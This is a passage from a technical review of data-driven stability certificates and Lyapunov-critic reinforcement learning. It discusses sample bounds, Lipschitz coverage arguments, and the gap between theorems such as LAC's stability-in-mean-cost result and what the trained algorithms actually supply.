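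### Whole trajectories as samples

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) treat each trajectory as one sample. A trajectory counts as a violation if the condition fails at any time, so no union bound over steps is needed. If 13,816 new trajectories contain no violation, then with the same confidence as before, at most 0.1% of trajectories violate the condition. This bound holds for the same policy, distribution of starting states and trajectory length.

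They also derived a bound that does not require convexity and holds for a certificate chosen using the same trajectories. The trained certificate must satisfy the condition with a margin γ along all n trajectories. If it has k parameters, the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition is then at most a constant times k·(ln n)³/(γ²n), plus a smaller term. This proves that the violation probability tends to zero as n grows, but the bound can be far too large to use. For k = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the factor k·(ln n)³/n alone is about 25.

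Boffi and colleagues therefore measured the error on test data. One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that received a random push and returned to standing under a hand-tuned controller. They trained a network v as its Lyapunov function and tested it on 10,000 further pushes, counting a violation if v did not decrease as required at any of 199 steps. With 50,000 training runs, the median 99% upper bound on the violation rate over 30 trials was 1.11%. When they instead set aside a tenth of the training runs for the test, the median bound was 1.99%. A test with no violations in 10,000 runs would have given a bound of 0.05%, so the typical learned function failed on some pushes.

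A second experiment involved learning a contraction metric for a system with six state variables. A contraction metric is a measure of distance under which nearby trajectories approach each other. This training problem was convex. With 4,000 samples, the median upper bounds were 5.85% on a test set and 8.02% on a validation set. Both experiments ran in simulation, where thousands of restarts are easy to run.

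Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, tested a real UR5e robot arm. They used 99 runs to learn a quadratic Lyapunov function for the gap between the commanded and actual velocities of two joints. Sensor noise made a strict decrease unrealistic, so they allowed a small tolerance. They then used 499 fresh runs and the formula

violation rate ≤ (violations)/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

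where m is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. With δ = 0.01, they report a bound of 7.39%. The square root contributes 6.79% of this, which leaves room for three violations in 499 runs. The formula is loose when violations are rare, and an exact binomial calculation with three violations would give about 2.0%.

Shen and colleagues claim that the arm is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, or 99%, but the 99% is the confidence that at most 7.39% of runs break the condition. The bound applies to runs with random initial velocities, and an obstacle-avoiding controller may produce a different mix of velocities. In their obstacle tests, the arm stayed out of the forbidden zones at all 20 combinations of settings chosen by their method, but entered them slightly at more aggressive settings with no tolerance.

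### Safety without a time limit

A test of 200-step runs does not cover later steps. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) removed this time limit for systems whose equations of motion are known but whose random disturbances follow an unknown distribution. They assume that the disturbances lie in a known bounded set and that every part of this set has a positive chance of occurring.

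Their method relies on a robust invariant set, a set of states that the system, once inside, cannot leave under any possible disturbance. In the earlier example x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.3 and 0.3, the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 is such a set, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. Wu and colleagues prove that the safe region contains a robust invariant set if and only if some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever.

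The method first computes a robust invariant set from the system's equations and the limits on the disturbances. It then uses sampled disturbances to find starting states from which the system reaches this set safely within a fixed time, with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the system is inside the set, safety no longer depends on the samples, so the certificate covers all future time, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the samples. The first step needs the equations, so the method does not apply to a system with unknown dynamics.

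### Covering every state

With a Lipschitz constant, showing that the violating share is small can be enough to rule out violations entirely. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the one-step change in v, with distance measured as the largest change in any variable. Suppose the test requires v to decrease by more than m at each sample. If v did not decrease at some state, every state in a box of half-width m/L around it would fail this stricter test. So if a hold-out test shows that the failing share is smaller than the box's share of the sampled region, no violating state can exist.

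The table gives the number of samples for m/L = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, with each variable between −1 and 1. The last column gives the number of points in a regular grid that comes within 0.05 of every state.

| State variables | Share filled by the box | Random samples | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | about 5,500 | 400 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 9 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |

The number of random samples needed therefore grows with dimension just as the number of grid points does, and it is about 14 times as large. The counts also assume that the whole box lies inside the sampled region. In a corner, only 1/4 of the box lies inside with two variables and 1/64 with six, so covering the corners multiplies the counts by 4 and 64. The grid also avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, so it is the better choice when an experimenter has a valid L and can start the system in any state.

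Boffi and colleagues obtained a similar result for trajectories. They assume that trajectories that start close together stay close together, so any starting point that violates the decrease condition is near one whose trajectory satisfies it. The condition then holds everywhere except near the edge of the region and in a ball around the target. In a simple case, shrinking the ball to radius ζ takes a number of trajectories proportional to k·ζ^(−2q), where q is the number of state variables. With ζ = 0.1, this expression equals 10,000k for two variables and 10¹²k for six. They argue that exponential growth in q is unavoidable without more knowledge of the system's structure.

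### Certificates for unknown systems

Ameneh Nejati, Majid Zamani and colleagues (2023) combined the scenario approach with a Lipschitz constant to certify systems with unknown dynamics. As Samari and colleagues present their theorem, a program first solves the scenario problem for the lowest μ and then checks whether

μ + L·r ≤ 0,

where r is a distance that depends on the samples. If the check passes, the condition holds in every state. With random samples, r comes from the scenario bound and the conclusion has confidence 1 − β. With a grid, r is the largest distance from any state to a grid point and the conclusion is certain, provided that L is correct and the system is deterministic. If the check fails, the program needs more samples or a different form of certificate.

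Using the same samples to choose the certificate further increases the number required. For a quadratic v with six state variables, the program optimizes 21 coefficients and μ. By Campi and Garatti's formula, the number of samples then rises from the table's 9 × 10⁸ to about 3.3 × 10⁹.

Barrier certificates, a related method for systems with random disturbances, bound the probability of reaching a hazard, much as neural supermartingales do. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) tightens each sampled constraint by L·ε^(1/q), where q is the number of variables. With ε = 0.001, this margin is 0.03L for two variables and 0.32L for six, so a certificate that passes in two dimensions may have far too little margin in six.

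All these methods need a value for L. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) points out that this requirement is circular, because the coefficients of a quadratic certificate determine L, but the program needs L to find them. It also suggests estimating L by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes in the data. This extrapolates beyond the largest observed slope, but the result is not a proven upper bound.

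Knowing the structure of the dynamics can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose an engineer knows that a system has the form x⁺ = ax + bu but not the values of a and b. Starting from x = 1, the control u = 0 moves the state to 2, and u = −1 then moves it to 3. These two noise-free steps give a = 2 and b = 1, so the control u = −1.5x halves x at every step and x² is a Lyapunov function. For a linear system with n state variables and m controls, a single run can suffice if it includes n + m linearly independent combinations of state and control, so a system with six state variables and two controls can need only eight recorded steps.

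Samari and colleagues describe similar methods for polynomial dynamics and for monotone systems, in which trajectories keep their order. These methods avoid the exponential number of samples by assuming a form for the dynamics, so their certificates are valid only if the real system has that form. If the measurements are noisy but their errors have a known limit, the certificate must hold for every system of the assumed form that could have produced the data.

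## Lyapunov critics trained alongside a policy

A Lyapunov critic is a neural network that acts as the stability Lyapunov function during training. It learns from the same recorded transitions as the policy, and the policy learns to choose actions that reduce the critic's output. This approach needs no model of the dynamics, grid or verifier, so it works for robots with dozens of state variables. However, training alone does not establish that the finished function decreases along the system's trajectories from every state.

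### The Lyapunov actor-critic

*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) for tasks in which a system must settle at a target or follow a reference signal. The cost c(x,a) of a step is the expected distance from the target or reference at the next state.

The critic v̂(x,a) is the sum of the squared outputs of a network, so it is never negative. Averaging it over the policy's actions in state x gives v(x). Training moves the critic towards either the expected sum of costs over the next N steps or the discounted cost value, c(x,a) + γ·v̂(x′,a′). The discounted value can rise along a trajectory if γ is too low, as shown earlier. The printed formula uses the highest value over all next actions a′, whereas the policy's own cost value would use the action the policy takes.

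For each recorded transition from x to x′, the algorithm calculates

g = v̂(x′,π(x′)) − v̂(x,a) + α₃·c(x,a),

where α₃ sets how fast v must fall. The average of g over a batch should be zero or below. As in other Lagrangian methods, a multiplier λ enforces this condition. For example, if the critic falls from 5 to 4.9 on average, the average cost is 2 and α₃ is 0.1, then g averages 0.1. The critic fell by only half the required 0.2, so λ rises.

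The policy minimises λ·g plus a term that keeps its actions random enough for exploration. The action a in g comes from the recorded data, so the policy can lower g only by choosing a better action at x′. Han and colleagues took a from the data because a policy that also controlled the middle term could satisfy the condition by raising v at the present state.

The update therefore resembles that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also trains the policy for low predicted cost and some randomness. The multiplier λ mainly changes the weight on low cost relative to randomness. This may well be a better training signal, but it does not force v to fall in any particular state.

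### Stability in mean cost

Let ℓ(x) be the expected cost of the policy's action in state x. Han and colleagues call a system stable in mean cost if the expected value of ℓ tends to zero from every starting state with ℓ(x) ≤ b. Their theorem gives two conditions for this:

- v(x) lies between α₁ℓ(x) and α₂ℓ(x) in every state, for some positive α₁ and α₂.
- Averaged over the states the policy visits in an infinitely long run, the expected change in v is at most −α₃ times the average of ℓ.

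The proof sums the changes in v over N steps. The total is the final value minus the starting value, and v is never negative, so the average change is at least −E[v(x₀)]/N. By the second condition, the average change is also at most −α₃ times the average cost, so the average cost is at most E[v(x₀)]/(α₃N), which tends to zero as N grows.

Stability in mean cost is weaker than convergence of every trajectory. Suppose a robot has a cost of 1 at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, and no cost otherwise. Its expected cost tends to zero, but almost every run has a cost of 1 infinitely often.

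### A condition that contains its conclusion

The theorem assumes that the system settles into a stationary distribution, a fixed long-run pattern of visits to states. The next state then has the same distribution as the present one, so the average change in v over a step is zero for any v with a finite average. The second condition therefore becomes 0 ≤ −α₃ × (average cost), which can hold only if the average cost is already zero.

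If the condition holds for one choice of v between the two bounds, it therefore holds for all of them, including ℓ itself. Unlike an ordinary decrease condition, which involves only single steps, this one requires the designer to check the same long-run average that the theorem is supposed to establish.

A negative average in real data comes from the early part of each episode, before the system has settled. Suppose the cost starts at 100 and its distance from 1 halves at every step, so it levels off at 1 instead of 0. If v = ℓ, then v falls by about 99 in total, and the total cost over N steps is about N + 198. With α₃ = 0.1, the condition holds for every episode of up to about 792 steps, even though the system never reaches its target.

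The printed proof also assumes that the probability density of the state stays below a fixed bound at all times. This conflicts with its conclusion for a system that settles at a single state, because the density there must grow without limit. Stating the condition for averages over N steps and then letting N grow avoids the conflict.

### What the algorithm supplies

Han and colleagues describe the stability guarantee as asymptotic in the number of data points, so they do not claim it for a finite batch. The algorithm uses finite batches, and it also differs from the theorem in other ways.

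| What the theorem uses | What the algorithm supplies |
|---|---|
| States from an infinitely long run of the current policy | A replay buffer of finite episodes, partly from older policies |
| An exact average | The average over a random batch |
| A function v between α₁ℓ and α₂ℓ in every state | A fitted network that is never negative, with no check of either bound |
| A unique stationary distribution | No test of whether one exists |
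| A chance of starting in every state with ℓ(x) ≤ b | The starting states that the simulator draws |
| A policy that meets the decrease condition | A penalty that grows while the batch average breaks the condition |

Training stops when the sampled condition holds. Even with unlimited data, an average over a replay buffer would reflect the mixture of policies that filled it, and the final policy may visit other states.

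### An average that hides a diverging run

If v falls by 1 at 99% of the sampled states and rises by 10 at the other 1%, the average change is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 10 = −0.89, so v decreases on average even though it rises at some states.

The violations could all occur in the same runs. Suppose a robot starts with v = 200 in each of 100 runs. In 99 of them, v falls by 1 per step until it reaches zero, and in the last run it rises by 10 per step forever. After 100 steps, v is 100 in each of the 99 runs and 1,200 in the last, an average of 111. If the cost equals v and α₃ is 0.005, the averaged condition holds for these episodes, even though the robot keeps moving further from its target in one of the 100 runs.

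Longer episodes would eventually reveal the problem. Once the good runs reach zero, the average of v rises by 0.1 per step, and it passes its starting value after 1,980 steps. A hold-out test that counted violating states would find the 1% immediately. Averaging hides the 1% because a decrease in one run offsets an increase in another.

The theorem excludes this example by assuming a unique stationary distribution, which a system with a diverging run does not have. For an unknown robot, however, the designer still needs to find out whether some runs diverge.

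### Recovery from disturbances

Han and colleagues tested LAC on simulated tasks that included balancing a pole on a cart, running, reaching with a robot arm, swimming, walking on four legs and controlling protein levels in two gene networks. They compared it with SAC and with a modified PPO version of Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method. They trained each method from 10 random initialisations.

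LAC converged in every task. SAC did about as well in four of them but sometimes failed on the gene networks, and it reached only a suboptimal gait on the four-legged robot. In tests from 20 random starting states, the protein levels under LAC always converged to the reference signal, while under SAC they diverged or kept oscillating.

Han and colleagues tested the robustness of policies that had already trained successfully. For the pole and a gene network, they changed physical parameters such as the length of the pole. LAC policies still worked, but SAC policies failed in all the changed environments. The researchers also applied disturbances of increasing size, with 100 trials at each size. LAC policies dropped the pole much less often than SAC or a standard optimal linear controller. LAC also did better on the gene network, the swimmer and the four-legged robot, but there was no clear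 difference on the robot arm.

These tests support the claim that LAC can produce more robust policies, although the paper reports the results mainly as plots. They do not show how much of the gain comes from the decrease condition. In a separate test, Han and colleagues applied a sudden push to the cart and compared critic targets covering 5, 10, 15, 20 and infinitely many future steps. Robustness fell as the horizon grew, so the choice of target alone had a substantial effect.

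### Ultimate boundedness and safety constraints

Many systems never settle exactly at a target but can stay near it. Han, Tian and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to this weaker goal in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems with Uniformly Ultimate Boundedness Stability*. Uniform ultimate boundedness means that the system enters a region within some finite time and then never leaves it. In their paper, the region contains all states whose constraint cost d(x) is below a limit η. A car pushed off course, for example, would return to its lane within a finite time and stay there.

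Their theorem applies the averaged decrease condition only to unsafe states, those with d(x) ≥ η. The average runs up to step N, the last step at which the system has any chance of being unsafe. If N is infinite, the average change in v tends to at least zero, but the condition requires it to be strictly negative. This contradiction proves that N is finite.

As in the earlier theorem, the condition can hold only if the conclusion is already true. The condition also excludes many realistic systems. If random gusts leave even a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe state at every step, N is infinite and no function v satisfies the condition.

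The theorem also bounds the expected constraint cost before step N by α₂b/α₃ + η, where b is the highest constraint cost at the start. The condition can hold only if α₃ is less than α₂, so this bound is always above b + η. For instance, if b = 2 and η = 1, the bound is always above 3.

Han and colleagues built two algorithms on this theorem. One adds a reward critic to LAC and keeps a separate buffer of transitions for the decrease condition. The other checks a sampled version of the condition at every policy update, to try to keep training safe too. They report better returns and safety than CPO or the method of Chow and colleagues on legged robots, robot arms and a quadrotor. *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019), a master's thesis on an early form of these methods, reports no constraint violations in its experiments.

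### Critics that do not depend on the reward

LAC needs a cost that measures distance from a target, so it does not suit tasks such as running as fast as possible. In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) trained a critic without using the reward. They used the training loss from *Neural Lyapunov Control* but replaced the equations of motion with recorded steps, calculating the rate of change of v as [v(x′) − v(x)]/Δt.

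This loss is zero for the function v = 0 on every system, stable or not, because that function is never negative, never rises and is zero at the target. The solver in the earlier method would have rejected it because a Lyapunov function must be positive away from the target. Without a solver, a low loss does not prove that v meets the Lyapunov conditions, even at the sampled states.

The policy trains with PPO, which uses an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. Chow's projection methods restrict the policy, but here Chang and Gao only change this estimate to

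(1 − β) × (ordinary advantage) + β × min(0, −rate of change of v).

The second term penalises actions that raise v, but a high reward can outweigh it. With β = 0.5, an action with an ordinary advantage of 3 that raises v at a rate of 2 still scores 0.5, so training makes it more likely.

Chang and Gao tested the method on five simulated systems. On a pendulum, policies trained with their method or LAC reached the upright position without first falling through the bottom, unlike policies trained with SAC or PPO. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, their method learned to follow a path, but LAC did not. All methods could steer a car along the training path, and Chang and Gao report that their policy also followed a new path well. On two walking and hopping robots, their method typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC, with a steadier posture.

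### Tolerating small violating regions

Chang and Gao did not expect v to fall everywhere. They relied on a theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020) about almost-Lyapunov functions, which may rise in small regions. It concerns the states where v lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, and has three main conditions:

- Outside the violating regions, v falls at a rate greater than a·v, for some a > 0.
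- Inside them, v may rise, but always more slowly than a times the lowest value of v in the band.
- Each connected violating region has a volume of at most ε, where ε is small enough for the system in question.

A trajectory that starts far enough below c₂ then never rises above c₂ and ends up at or just above c₁. The size of the regions matters because every state in a very small region is close to a state where v falls, and if the dynamics are smooth, v cannot behave very differently at the two states.

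This is a real stability theorem, and it rules out the diverging run in the earlier example. But knowing the total share of violating states is not enough to apply it, because 1% of the states could form one large region or thousands of tiny ones. The theorem also becomes harder to use with more state variables, because the margins around c₁ and c₂ contain a term proportional to ε^(1/n) for n variables. For ε = 0.0001, ε^(1/n) is 0.01 with two variables and 0.46 with twelve.

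To check the conditions, Chang and Gao divide the states into cells and test v at the centre of each. The required cell size depends on the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change of v, which cannot be determined from samples of an unknown system. With only ten cells per variable, a grid for the quadrotor would have 10¹² cells. Chang and Gao report a level set that meets the conditions for the quadrotor but give no cell count or Lipschitz constant.

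### Checks of trained critics

Chang and Gao also compared four candidate functions on the pendulum by testing points spread evenly over its angle and angular velocity.

| Function and policy | Where the decrease condition failed |
|---|---|
| Their critic, with the policy trained alongside it | A few small regions near the centre of the chosen level set |
| LAC's critic, with its own policy | Few places overall, but more near the target |
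| A function fitted afterwards to a PPO policy | Many more states, with no usable region |
| A quadratic function from the linearized pendulum, with Chang and Gao's policy | Too many states to meet the almost-Lyapunov conditions |

LAC's policy stabilized the pendulum in every sampled trajectory, although its critic failed the check near the target. A failed check can therefore reflect a poor critic rather than a poor policy. The results also suggest that training the policy and critic together makes a usable certificate easier to find.

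Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar check after training their own method. Chang and Gao's critic learns only from the current policy's data, which requires many new samples. Gill and Constantiescu instead train a critic v̂(x,a) on older data. As in LAC, the next value depends on the current policy's action, so a transition remains useful after the policy changes. Their loss also requires v to fall at some minimum rate μ, which rules out the function v = 0. But they propose removing μ when using the loss to certify stability, which allows v = 0 again.

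They added this critic to SAC and compared the combined method with SAC alone, PPO, LAC and Chang and Gao's method on a pendulum with a weak motor. Over 10 random seeds and 100,000 training steps, the combined method earned the highest reward and converged fastest. In a sample trajectory after training, it also brought the pendulum closest to upright.

Gill and Constantiescu found that, along simulated trajectories, their critic violated the decrease condition much less often than the critics from LAC and Chang and Gao's method. They did not check the almost-Lyapunov conditions. Both papers show the pendulum violations as coloured dots and give no percentages, so the failure rates are unknown.

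### Twin networks for navigation

In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) use a learned v while the robot is running. They train two networks, v(x) and another that predicts v after a given action. The policy learns to choose actions with a high predicted reward and a low predicted v at the next step.

A planner then finds a collision-free path of waypoints, but the robot may cut corners or overshoot. If v really decreased, a robot in state x would never leave the level set of states with values up to v(x). A monitor therefore computes a circle on the floor that should contain every position in this set. It repeatedly moves the robot's target along the path to the point with the largest circle that touches no hazard.

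The safety argument depends on two unproven steps. No test establishes that v decreases, so the robot might leave the level set. The program also finds the radius by a gradient search, which can miss the furthest point. If the level set extends 1.2 metres from the target but the search finds only 1 metre, the monitor will accept a hazard 1.1 metres away. To save time, the program stores radii for a finite list of levels and rounds up to the next level. The paper's only theorem shows that this rounding gives a large enough circle if the stored radii are correct.

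Xiong and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym and a custom environment with four robots, including a four-legged one with 58 degrees of freedom. The maps ranged from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 units. They report that the method had significantly fewer safety violations and reached the goal more often than CPO and methods that penalise collisions in the reward. Their method also uses a planner and a map of the hazards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lyapunov function.

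### Larger systems without a proof

The strongest argument for Lyapunov critics is the range of systems they can handle, including some much larger than the verified systems described earlier. Formal verification is not currently possible for a robot with 58 degrees of freedom and unknown dynamics, so the realistic alternative is a policy trained without regard to stability. A critic that improves on that policy's recovery from disturbances is useful even without a proof of stability, and a designer can measure how often the finished policy fails with a hold-out test.

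Newer methods mostly change the training signal. An earlier paper, *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019), added a third network that learns to disturb the system during training. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) combines the Lyapunov condition with a barrier function for safety. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) adjusts the parameters of the decrease condition during training. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and Liang, 2025) replaces the one-step condition with a multi-step one.

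*Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) still uses the averaged condition and extends it to networks of connected subsystems, each with its own critic. It claims that "extensive data analysis" can verify the decrease. Without further assumptions, no finite amount of data can verify a decrease averaged over an infinite run.

The original theorem proves only that a policy is stable in mean cost if it meets the theorem's conditions. It does not prove that LAC will find such a policy, or that a policy which passes the sampled test meets the conditions. Some later users have nevertheless read the theorem as a statement about the algorithm. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chose LAC partly because it "has been proved to be able to learn policies with guaranteed stability".
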